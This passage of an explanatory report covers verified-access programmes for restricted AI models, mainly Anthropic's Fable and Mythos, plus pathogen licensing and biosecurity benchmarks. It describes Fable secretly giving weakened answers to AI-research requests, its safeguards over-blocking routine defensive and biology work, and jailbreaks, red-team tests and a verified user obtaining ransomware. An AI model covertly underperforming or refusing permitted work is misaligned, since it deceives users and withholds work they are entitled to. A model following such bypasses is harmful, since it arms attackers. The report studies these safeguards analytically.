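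OpenAI has disclosed one technical fault in its identity verification, which affected some individual Blue accounts. It removed those accounts' access, apologised, and told the users to apply again without promising to approve them. On its help page, OpenAI does not say how many accounts were affected or whether any belonged to people who should not have passed verification.

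## Anthropic's two versions of one model

OpenAI trains separate models for its most trusted cybersecurity customers, while Anthropic sells one model under two names: Fable, which anyone can buy, and Mythos, which has fewer safeguards and is for vetted users. Because the two share a model, a problem with one can affect the other. When researchers got around Fable's safeguards in June 2026, vetted users also lost access to Mythos. Anthropic has since built a three-tier verification programme that gives individual researchers access to its newest models, but not for all of their work.

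### Mythos Preview and its uninvited users

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company would not sell it to the public. Anthropic instead offered it through Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that run or protect important software. Tolomia (2026) reports in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* that Glasswing started with about 50 members, and that members had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by the time Anthropic expanded the programme in June.

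Unauthorized users had access to the model from its first day. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) first reported this on 21 April, about two weeks after the announcement. According to The Next Web, the users belonged to a private Discord channel where people gather information about unreleased AI models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, reports that one of them was an Anthropic contractor. The group used leaked knowledge of the company's past practices to guess where to find the model.

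The group showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration to prove it had access. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Bloomberg's source, reported that the group had used the model regularly but not for cybersecurity. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a contractor's environment and had no evidence that the access extended any further.

This was diversion, though apparently by curious people rather than criminals. David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, thought a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. He also took the leak as a sign that China already had the model, but that is a guess. The people involved reportedly got access through a contractor, not a Glasswing member, so stricter vetting of members would not have stopped them. A company that restricts a model to a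 few dozen organisations also has to control access by everyone who helps run it.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

At the start of June, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that releasing such a model to everyone would take highly robust safeguards, which it and, to its knowledge, every other developer had "yet to develop". On 9 June, it released Fable 5 to the public and declared the new safeguards robust enough. It had been working on them for months and had doubled the staff on the problem in the last month, so it presumably knew how close they were to being ready.

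Anthropic added new classifiers to Fable to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. The older Claude Opus 4.8 answered flagged requests. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Mythos 5 went to organisations that already had Mythos Preview, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Fable and Mythos 5 cost the same, less than half as much as Mythos Preview, so a customer could not get the less restricted version by paying more.

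Fallback works differently for software developers. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, a company that connects its own program to the model receives, by default, a notice that a request was blocked and the reason for it. The company can then send the request to another model itself or ask Anthropic to do so automatically. If the company did neither, its program would stop there.

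The cybersecurity classifier checks in two stages, like Anthropic's classifier for weapons-related subjects. Anthropic tested it on ExploitBench, where models try to turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working exploits and get credit for each step towards one. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 earned 78% of the available credit and Opus 4.8 40%. Fable's classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns.

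An attacker who triggers the fallback still has a capable assistant in Opus 4.8. CyberScoop described its capabilities as impressive but not unique. The fallback protects against the attacker only if the classifier fires before the stronger model has done much of the attacker's work.

At launch, fewer than 5% of sessions involved any fallback. The blogger Zvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, defended the trade by arguing that ordinary users were never going to get Mythos, so their choice was between Opus 5% of the time and Opus all of the time. That is a good answer for most programmers but a poor one for people whose whole job falls within the flagged subjects, because they pay Fable's higher price and mostly get Opus.

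Anthropic also began keeping all traffic to both versions for 30 days, including traffic from business customers and from people using another company's cloud service. The stored records help Anthropic spot attacks split into innocent-looking requests. The company promised not to train on this data, to log each time a person looked at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

Some businesses did not want Anthropic to hold their data. In September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keeps the records in the customer's cloud storage while automated checks continue to run. TechSpot called this a shift from Anthropic's earlier position that it needed to retain data for its most advanced models. By default, the customer's staff would do any human review, so the system should work better against a rogue employee than against a dishonest company.

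### The safety margin

Anthropic set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that it knew were probably harmless. It calls this band of requests the *safety margin* and explains it in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

To see how the margin works, suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 100 for risk, and only requests that deserve 70 or more would really help an attacker. If the classifier blocks requests that score 70 or more, an attacker who can disguise a request that deserves 85 so that it scores 65 will get an answer. If it blocks at 50 or more, it still stops that request. The same disguise now works only on requests that deserve between 50 and 70, which are harmless. But the classifier also blocks every honest request in that range.

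For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much wider than in any earlier launch. It expected people to find some jailbreaks and wanted most of them to reach only harmless material. It worried most about a *universal jailbreak*, one method that unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviour. Before the launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for one for rewards, and none succeeded, but the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had made progress towards one after brief testing.

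A wide margin makes verified access more valuable, because most of the people it blocks are harmless and a credential could let Anthropic answer them without loosening safeguards for everyone else. In June, though, security workers outside Glasswing could not get a credential for Mythos. Anthropic recommended that they apply for looser safeguards on Opus 4.8 instead.

### The hidden limits on AI research

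Fable 5 also launched with a restriction that users could not see. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic had disclosed it in a paragraph of a 319-page safety document. If Fable detected a request about cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train a large model, it would give a deliberately weakened answer without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

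Anthropic was worried about helping other developers build powerful systems without adequate safeguards. Its terms already barred customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and it argued that an automatic limit would stop the customers most willing to break them.

Researchers found the paragraph within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the hidden restriction appalling. Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, called it "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the case that AI safety was a cover for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for the same research it was obstructing elsewhere. Anthropic apologised the day after the launch, admitted it had made the wrong trade-off, and promised to make the limits visible. By 11 June, it was openly sending flagged requests of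 this kind to an Opus model, as it did with other flagged requests.

Secrecy makes a restriction harder to evade, because a person who sees a block can keep rewording the request until it gets through. But it also hides mistakes. A researcher whose training code ran badly could not have known whether the cause was their own work, the model's ability or Anthropic's interference. Someone flagged by mistake would not have known to complain, and Anthropic needs such complaints to correct its classifiers. By contrast, the Pentagon had told civilians about the deliberate error in GPS, so they knew to correct for it.

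Making the limits visible did not give honest researchers a way around them. The two access programmes Anthropic later announced for Mythos cover cybersecurity and the life sciences, and neither is meant for AI researchers.

### The June suspension

Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Their report reached the US government. On Friday 12 June, three days after the launch, the government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

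The order took effect immediately and barred foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using either version. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both versions for everyone, including American users of Fable, whom the order did not exclude. The Glasswing partners lost access to Mythos, although the bypass concerned Fable. Anthropic had vetted these partners as organisations, so it knew little about the citizenship of their individual users.

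On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations regain access to Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating access for the remaining Glasswing partners, including those overseas.

Anthropic maintains that the bypass was minor. It found that several weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same demonstration. Anthropic believes the Amazon researchers had reached into the safety margin and obtained only routine defensive help. It had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but comparing Fable with weaker models is the right test, because a jailbreak matters mainly if it gives attackers something they could not get elsewhere.

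The company nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. If Anthropic is right that the bypass gave attackers nothing new, the change inconvenienced honest programmers for little gain in security. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered both extraordinarily strong.

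Part of the difficulty was that nobody had an agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic proposed scoring each one on four points:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how much skill and effort an attacker needs to make use of it
- how easily an attacker could learn of it

Anthropic began drafting a common standard for scoring bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. By Anthropic's account, the June bypass would have scored low on at least the first criterion. A shared standard might have helped the government decide whether to act, but it would not have helped Anthropic comply with the order. To comply, the company needed to know its users' nationality, which none of its safety checks had recorded.

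### Blocked work and the September changes

Security workers complained about Fable 5 from the start. Rob T. Lee, the chief AI officer of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that Fable passed his routine defensive work to Opus 4.8, including responding to break-ins, detecting attacks and basic forensics. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the model but described its safeguards as "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Infosecurity Magazine's *New Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All, Anthropic Announces* reported the opposite worry from other experts, who warned that the safeguards might not be enough.

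Anthropic's main answer to the complaints came with Fable 5.1 in September. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, people using Claude Code, its coding tool, could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. The company also describes this as a 60% cut in false positives. Part of the drop came from allowing Fable 5.1 to search for software flaws, which Fable 5 could not do, so the figure doesn't show how much better the classifier became at telling harmless requests from harmful ones.

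The new rule depends on what kind of code the user supplies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 explains that the model may look for flaws in source code, the text that programmers write, but not in compiled programs, the form in which most software reaches customers. A company has the source code of its own products, while an attacker often has only the compiled version. The type of code is therefore a sensible but rough proxy for who is asking, and it requires no identity check. Attackers can also read open-source code, and an honest researcher who studies another company's product may have only the compiled program.

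Fable 5.1 also continued to send Opus models requests for exploit writing and penetration testing, in which a tester attacks a system with its owner's permission. It blocked more defensive coding than Opus 5 did, because Anthropic kept a wider safety margin for the stronger model.

Allowing more requests did not obviously make the safeguards easier to defeat. Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic hired to attack them, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without getting a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. Its testers got an exploit in four sessions, but a weaker model supplied the crucial parts each time. Another firm, Gray Swan, ran an automated attacker on 200 harmful or dual-use questions and got useful information on two, both dual-use. Neither test measured what a criminal could do with months to spend, and Anthropic considers jailbreaking the safeguards extremely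 difficult but not impossible.

### A single level of verification

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program is for security workers whose requests the safeguards block. It began in April 2026 with Opus 4.7 and offered everyone the same level of access. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) describes an early application. Helton, a security researcher, had asked Claude Code to find interesting patterns in some new settings for Git, a program that tracks changes to code. The safeguards blocked the request as a violation of Anthropic's policy, and the error message linked to the application form.

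Anthropic approved Helton within days for dual-use security work, but not for uses such as writing ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. Helton then asked Claude Code for ransomware, and it wrote some. This one published test shows that approval for legitimate work also let through something Anthropic meant to keep blocked. It does not show how often this happened or whether the ransomware would have worked in a real attack.

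Helton compares the programme with the checks banks must make on their customers. A bank confirms a customer's identity, learns the account's normal activity so that it can spot anything unusual, and looks more closely at customers who pose more risk. Helton found the identity check rather weak, and the ransomware suggests that the check for unusual activity was weak too. Anthropic now requires everyone in the programme to accept data retention so that it can monitor for misuse, except for some organisations that are already exempt. Monitoring may catch a user who does what Helton did, but only after the model has answered.

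An approval email from early September shows how broad the single level was. In *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), Anthropic told one applicant that it would no longer block basic penetration testing, simulated attacks or bug bounty work by default. (In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders who report flaws in its products.) The approval covered only one organisation's account.

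### Three tiers

In October Anthropic split the programme into three tiers and added Mythos. The table shows the rules as of December 2026, taken from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it covers | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques |
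| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Proofs | Photo ID for individuals, registration details for organisations, a description of the work | As for Defense, plus evidence of skill and real testing work | As for Defense, plus authority to test such systems and an account of what Red Team Access does not allow |
| Security the applicant must have | A second login check, frequent replacement of access keys | Login that resists phishing, company-controlled devices, background checks | As for Red Team, plus single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices |
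| Limit on users | None by default; an individual's access covers only that person | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer because of demand | None; Anthropic reviews each organisation with the US government |
| Barred activities | Mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference, any request with stated malicious intent | The same | The same |

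Approval changes only the cybersecurity safeguards. The restrictions on biology stay in place for everyone in this programme. Approval reduces false positives, but Anthropic warns that verified users may still encounter refusals and blocks on work that their tier allows.

An applicant can fail for reasons unrelated to skill. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), from October, explains that the company considers the laws where an organisation operates and whether anyone could force it to hand over its access. The company is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve armies, intelligence agencies or the police. These are reasonable precautions against access reaching the wrong people, but an honest firm can do little if its country's laws count against it.

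### A lone researcher and a small firm

A researcher who works alone and lives on bug bounties needs a paid Claude plan, because the programme is closed to free accounts. She signs in to Anthropic's verification website, applies as an individual, describes her work and accepts the terms. She must also show a physical passport or driving licence, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to reply in two days. If it approves her, her access switches on automatically. If it turns her down, she can try again after seven days.

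Her approval includes Mythos 5.2, which gives her more than OpenAI's Daybreak Blue would, since Daybreak Blue leaves the safeguards on OpenAI's newest models unchanged. On the Pro plan, she has to buy extra credits to use Mythos. She can have it analyse malware or confirm that a flaw is real, but writing exploits requires Red Team Access, which she can't get however good her record is. In practice, it may be hard to separate confirming a flaw from writing an exploit, since exploiting a flaw is a convincing way to confirm it.

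The old single level of approval covered basic penetration testing, which is open only to organisations under the new tiers. Existing members kept their old access to the models they were already using, but newcomers working alone get stronger models for a narrower range of tasks.

Now take a firm of five people that tests clients' systems. It needs a Claude Enterprise account or one for connecting software directly to the models, because the Team plan qualifies only for Defense Access. An administrator applies for the whole firm. A larger competitor could prove its standing with a recognised testing accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A small firm without such proof has to show all of the following:

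- a business registration at least one year old
- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with certificates in offensive security
- a client reference, a contract summary or a test report from the past 12 months, with confidential details removed

This route matters because accreditation favours established companies and excludes a firm that opened six months ago, or one whose best tester never took an exam. A firm using this route must also meet the security requirements in the table, which could mean buying new equipment. If it qualifies for Defense Access, it gets that while Anthropic considers the rest of its application.

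Even after approval for Red Team Access, the firm cannot use the programme for its main business, which is work on clients' systems, because members may by default use it only on their own. It has to apply again to offer a *managed service*, in which its staff operate the model and clients receive only finished work that staff have checked. Anthropic aims to decide on this second application in about a week. At the target speeds, the two applications in a row would take at least three weeks, and Red Team reviews are currently running late.

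The firm needs separate approval for each service it adds, and it can be removed for serving clients without that approval. Anthropic is not yet accepting applications for products that let clients type their own requests to the model. OpenAI's ban on reselling Daybreak serves the same purpose as these rules.

An administrator then has to switch on access for a particular group of staff. Administrators count towards the limit of 75, and if the firm exceeds it, everybody loses access until the firm removes someone. This should not affect a firm of five people, but it gives a large company a strong reason to keep its list short.

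From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will require a login method that resists phishing and will no longer allow API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach the model. Like OpenAI's hardware key rule, the change guards against stolen accounts, but anyone who runs automated tools will have to do some new setup.

### Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the current versions, keep the same arrangement. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2 to verified security workers and life scientists at prices a fifth lower than Mythos 5's. It still retains data for 30 days by default, and programme members who already have an exemption can keep it until Enterprise Frontier Safeguards becomes available to them.

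Model names have become a poorer guide to the gap between restricted and public models. Anthropic restricted Mythos 5.1 in September because of its abilities. In October it called Opus 5.5, which is on general sale, its most capable model yet for cybersecurity. With its safeguards off, Opus 5.5 scores 67.6% on CyScenarioBench, one of the company's tests of hacking ability, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 76.3% for Mythos 5.2. Within about a month, an ability Anthropic had reserved for vetted users was present in a model anyone could buy, limited only by its safeguards. The verification programme therefore covers Opus and Sonnet models as well as Mythos.

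## Licences for dangerous pathogens, and for AI help with biology

An American laboratory needs government approval to keep live anthrax, and a scientist who wants a leading AI model's full help with virology now needs approval from the company that runs it. The pathogen rules are more than twenty years old, so there is some evidence of how much they burden researchers and whom they let through. Some of that evidence gives reason to doubt vetting. According to the FBI, a government scientist who already had clearance carried out the anthrax attacks that led to the modern rules.

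### The select agent rules

The United States calls its most tightly controlled pathogens and toxins *select agents*. It began regulating them after 1995, when Larry Wayne Harris, a member of a white supremacist group, ordered plague bacteria by post from a supplier of laboratory cultures. The first rules covered only shipments, so a laboratory that already had anthrax did not have to report it.

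In autumn 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Congress responded with the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 and the Bioterrorism Act of 2002, which extended the controls on shipping select agents to cover possessing them.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run the programme together. A laboratory registers with one of them, lists the agents it wants to keep, and appoints an official responsible for its compliance. The FBI then checks everyone who will have access against criminal, immigration and other records. The law excludes people convicted of serious crimes, users of illegal drugs, people whom a court has committed to a mental institution, and most citizens of countries the United States lists as sponsors of terrorism, among others. Inspectors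 visit the laboratory, and its registration lasts at most three years.

The FBI checks only for a disqualifying record, and leaves the employer to judge whether someone is a competent scientist and has a good reason to want the agent.

The rules exempt some people who have little to do with the danger. A hospital that finds a select agent in a patient's sample does not have to register if it reports the discovery and promptly destroys the sample or passes it to a registered laboratory. The government also excludes some weakened strains, including the anthrax strain used to vaccinate livestock.

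### What the rules cost, and what they missed

Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010) tried to measure the burden in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States*. They analysed the published research on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002. More papers appeared each year, more people wrote them, and new authors kept entering the field. But measured by papers per million dollars of American research funding, select agent research became roughly two to five times as expensive.

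The rules probably don't account for all of that increase. The government spent heavily on biodefence after the attacks, and some of the money went to new buildings and drug development, which produce few papers. Research funded by a sudden rise in grants also takes years to appear in journals. Still, a laboratory that has to guard rooms, keep inventories and wait for clearances will spend more on each experiment, so some of the increase is to be expected.

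Collaboration with foreign scientists grew in Ebola research but shrank in anthrax research that did not involve live, virulent bacteria. The decline is strange because that work needed the least control. Researchers may have been avoiding anthrax altogether, though publication records can't show why collaboration fell.

Later audits found problems that did not involve malicious people. In 2015 the Defense Department discovered that one of its laboratories had sent live anthrax, which it believed was dead, to almost 200 laboratories over 12 years. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported 21 cases since 2003 in which laboratories had failed to kill a pathogen completely, about twice as many as the programme had reported. In 2017 the GAO added that inspections might not target the riskiest activities, and that the CDC and the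 Department of Agriculture were not fully independent of the laboratories they oversaw because they ran some of them.

### The cleared scientist

In August 2008 the FBI named Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at the Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, as the sender of the 2001 anthrax letters. He had died by suicide the week before, so the case never went to trial.

The FBI's scientific evidence linked the spores to a flask that Ivins looked after. The National Research Council reviewed this work in 2011 and found the evidence consistent with that origin, but concluded that science alone could not establish where the spores came from. In 2014 the GAO criticised how the FBI had validated its genetic tests. Some of Ivins's colleagues never accepted the FBI's conclusion that he sent the letters. The FBI also relied on circumstantial evidence, such as Ivins's late nights in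 the laboratory before the letters went out. This evidence is suggestive but not decisive.

If the FBI was right that Ivins was the attacker, almost any vetting scheme would have admitted him. He had a long career in biodefence, a respected employer and an excellent reason to handle anthrax. He kept working at Fort Detrick for years after the new background checks began. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts later found that his mental health history should have led the Army to withhold clearance, so a check that went deeper than a database search might have excluded him.

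The government has since moved in that direction. In 2012 it put the most dangerous agents in a top tier. Employers must now assess whether people are suitable before giving them access to these agents, and keep assessing them afterwards.

If the FBI was wrong, we can learn little about vetting from the letters, because nobody knows whether the attacker had passed any check. Either way, one attack is far too little evidence to estimate what share of malicious people a licence lets through. In the earlier cost model, the most dangerous material needed a tier that admitted fewer than about 0.3% of them. The officials who run the select agent programme cannot show that it meets that standard, and an AI company would find it at least as hard to show that its own tier does.

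### Most people asking about biology are not biologists

Pathogen licences control physical samples, but anyone can read most of the published research on anthrax. An AI company that restricts help with biology is restricting explanations, and far more people want explanations than samples. For example, a patient puzzled by a blood test may well ask a chatbot about infection.

Fable 5 launched in June 2026 with a classifier that sent nearly all biology questions, including harmless ones, to a weaker model. Anthropic says the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months while it built a more precise classifier. It spent part of the summer rewriting the classifier's *constitution*, the written rules that define what to block, to describe benign uses in detail. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes, and Anthropic retrained the classifier on new examples.

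The update of 7 August cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. People could now ask Fable 5 about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology, and doctors could get more help with clinical work. Nobody had to show an identity document. A better classifier was therefore enough to meet much of the legitimate demand that the first one had blocked.

However, the 85% figure is easy to misread. In August Anthropic described it as a fall in biology-related fallbacks across its products, and a month later as a fall in how often the safeguards blocked benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. If most people who ask about biology are patients and students, these descriptions could both be accurate even if a working virologist noticed no change.

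Anthropic also did not publish how often the new classifier misses harmful requests. It says only that it verified the classifier would still generally catch harmful requests and dual-use research. Ignoring 85% of a classifier's flags at random would also reduce fallbacks by 85%, so the improvement can't be judged without the miss rate. SecureBio's test of OpenAI's Astra, described earlier, reported both numbers.

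Outsiders have little other information to judge by. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, posted on the forum LessWrong, objects that Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of the model's chemical and biological dangers, though it let outside groups examine a nearly finished version for several other dangers.

### What a verified biologist can get

Scientists still blocked from Fable's full abilities miss out on help with protein design that could save a drug company months. Many medicines work by attaching to a particular target in the body, and designing a protein that does so is often an early step towards a drug. Typically, 10% to 15% of designs succeed. Anthropic had outside laboratories test designs by Mythos 5.1, and nearly half worked, across 12 targets.

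Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives life science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards designed for professional research and development. All other safeguards stay in place. Anthropic developed the program with the US government. When Mythos 5.1 came out in September, the first participants had enrolled, and only a set of American organisations could use the model. By the time of Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic, researchers could apply for themselves.

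The programme covers Opus models because the gap between them and Mythos has narrowed in biology, as it has in hacking. On a 24-hour test of protein design, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off.

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* invites organisations to apply to use the company's mainline models for legitimate life sciences work. Those that need its most capable biology models apply separately for GPT-Rosalind. Applicants must prove their identity, their affiliation and their authority to apply for the organisation. The research must also fit the institution's normal work, so a vaccine company can ask for help with vaccines more easily than a software firm can.

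Approved uses include drug development, public health, teaching supervised by an institution, and due diligence, in which an investor checks a biotechnology company's claims before investing. A customer may use the access only for the activities described in its application.

The terms make the customer responsible for much of the policing. It must have channels for reporting misconduct, controls against rogue employees, and a named person who oversees staff use of the programme. It must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects unauthorised access or misuse, and it generally has to cover OpenAI's costs if a third party brings a claim over a breach. OpenAI can end access at any time without a refund.

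OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a scheme that gives selected institutions more detailed answers in dual-use areas but still blocks anything associated with weapons or other acute risks. OpenAI admits that its normal safeguards cause some researchers a lot of friction. It considers an applicant's biosafety and security controls as well as its intended use. Institutions have to request an application from their OpenAI account representative, so those without a representative would presumably struggle to apply.

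Neither OpenAI route is open to a person working alone. This is stricter than OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, where individuals can apply for the lower tier.

### Setting access by the power of the tool

Like chatbots, specialised models trained on biological data can pose risks. Scientists use them to predict the shape of a protein or design a new one. A model that forecasts how deadly or contagious a new virus will become could help vaccine makers prepare, but it could also help someone design a worse virus. Academics build many of these tools and have traditionally given them away.

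*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes sorting these tools into four levels of risk. It was written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that also works on biological threats, after interviews with developers and biosecurity experts. Anyone may download a level 1 tool, which has very little potential for misuse. At the other three levels, users must meet tests of legitimacy that get stricter as the risk rises.

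How a developer shares a tool matters as much as what the tool can do. A developer can release any combination of a model's code, its training data and its *weights*, the numbers it learned in training. The code alone may be enough for other scientists to judge the method. With the code and data, a well-equipped user can rebuild the model. With the code and weights, anyone competent can run the model, remove its safeguards and pass it on, and the developer can never take it back.

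Developers can instead keep the model on their own computers and let people send it requests through an application programming interface (API). They can then monitor how people use the tool and cut off their access. Carter and Butchello would let developers who do this apply the looser user checks of a lower risk level. A scientist without sufficient credentials to download the tool might therefore still be able to use it. Some of their interviewees added that an API with a basic check could also keep out AI agents acting on their own.

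This is the most attractive part of the framework, because it lets in more honest users without giving up control. A practical weakness is that running a service for strangers costs a university laboratory money every month, while putting weights online costs almost nothing. Carter and Butchello therefore ask research funders to provide free or cheap computing to developers who follow the rules.

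Some scientific resources already restrict access in this way. GISAID, an international database of influenza genomes, asks users to register with an institutional email address and accept its terms. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of AlphaFold 3, its model of protein structure, through an interface, but gives the weights only to people with an academic or other noncommercial affiliation. These light checks would not stop a determined liar, but they suggest that researchers tolerate some gatekeeping when it is quick.

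### Letting institutions vouch for their scientists

*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) starts from the rules against money laundering. Banks can't tell from one payment whether money is dirty, so they establish who each customer is and watch for transactions that don't fit that customer. Biological design tools pose a similar problem. Software can compare a new protein with known dangerous ones, but it can't reliably predict what a protein unlike any known one will do, so a filter that inspects only the output will miss the cases that worry people most.

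The scheme has three layers:

1. A researcher applies through their university, company or hospital, which confirms who they are and vouches for the project. The developer keeps a list of institutions it trusts and demands more of them for more dangerous tools.
2. Software compares each design with known pathogens and hazardous functions. If a flagged design doesn't fit the stated project, the developer can freeze it and ask questions.
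3. The developer follows each user's activity over months. A build-up of warning signs leads to a review, and only a person can suspend the account.

Someone developing a flu vaccine will naturally produce sequences that resemble viral proteins, so a reviewer would let the work continue. The same sequences would be suspicious if they came from someone who claimed to be studying mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy. The AI developer can spot this mismatch because the credential includes the user's stated purpose, which an identity check alone would not provide.

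Institutions would have a reason to vouch carefully, since one that repeatedly vouched for bad users could lose access for all its staff. Developers would also share lists of the people and institutions they had excluded, so that someone banned by one company could not move to the next. This would address displacement better than any programme a single company could run. But a scientist excluded by mistake would also be shut out by every company using the list, so a shared list would be hard to justify without a quick, independent appeal.

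Feldman and colleagues think the burden on honest researchers would be small, since it would add one more approval to the many they already need for grants and laboratory work. I am less confident, because select agent research became more expensive after it was regulated. But those rules also require guarded rooms and inventories of physical samples, so an access form for software should cost much less.

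### Sorting biology by content

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a SecureBio benchmark for chatbots, tries to sort biology by how dangerous it is, which Feldman and colleagues think is unreliable. The two groups disagree less than it seems, because a question written in English is easier to judge than the function of a protein nobody has seen before. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the benchmark's 542 test questions by hand, and every question needed consensus approval through three rounds of review. The questions are divided into three sets.

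| Set | Questions | Typical content | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | Obtaining live high-risk pathogens, evading the checks on orders for synthetic DNA | Nobody, except specially vetted people testing the safeguards |
| Biomedical dual-use research of concern | 149 | Detailed general methods for engineering viruses or measuring their quantity | Verified scientists |
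| Related Biology | 144 | Harmless biology, and general or widely known facts about risky subjects | Everyone |

The first set is deliberately narrow. Marshall and colleagues suggest leaving this material out of training data as well as refusing requests for it. They also label the questions that involve select agents, so a company could be stricter about the same pathogens that the government controls.

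This division does more to protect a verified tier than a tougher identity check would. If nobody can unlock the material that could start a pandemic, a dishonest scientist who passes the check gains much less. The tier no longer has to meet the 0.3% standard, or anything close to it, for the answers it does unlock. The drawback is that the few honest researchers whose work needs the pandemic material would have to get help from colleagues.

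SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* gives results for 52 models from ten large developers. On the two sets of questions that models should not answer for ordinary users, the most permissive model refused under 10% and the strictest refused almost all. The best open-weight model refused less than half. SecureBio estimates that open-weight models are only about four months behind closed ones in ability, and concludes that even the strongest safeguards offer little practical security while permissive open-weight models of similar ability are available.

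Nearly every model answered nearly all the questions in the third set, and the lowest score was 75%. The models mostly refused borderline questions there, not basic biology. In *RefusalBench*, by contrast, three models refused more than half of the legitimate research questions. The results probably differ because the benchmarks are based on different assumptions about the user. A virologist's routine question about engineering a virus belongs in BioTIER's middle set, where a refusal counts as correct because the user is unverified, whereas *RefusalBench* counts a refusal of legitimate research as an error. Both approaches are reasonable, and a verified tier is meant for questions of this kind.

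The safeguards also changed while SecureBio was testing them. Over three months, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro became almost 30% more likely to refuse dangerous questions without refusing more harmless ones, because Google had added a filter outside the model. This suggests that companies can improve their safeguards without obstructing more biologists, at least up to a point. GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 became more permissive over the same period, and Claude Opus 4.8 barely changed.

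Some of BioTIER's questions hide a risky request inside a research scenario, but it does not yet test jailbreaks or judge how useful an answer would be. It tested models with ordinary public access, so it offers no evidence on whether a verified tier would admit the right people. Marshall and colleagues also raise a problem that affects any single company's tier. Different models miss different risky requests, so a patient attacker can put each part of a project to whichever model will answer it.

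It is uncertain how much harm those answers would do. Marshall and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which novices attempted laboratory tasks relevant to virology, some with help from mid-2025 AI models. The help made no statistically significant difference overall, although there were signs of improvement on some steps. The trial could have missed a real effect because so many people in both groups failed to finish, and the models it tested are now old. Anthropic's own assessments found that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant help unavailable elsewhere.

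### Borrowed accounts, missing institutions and hidden motives

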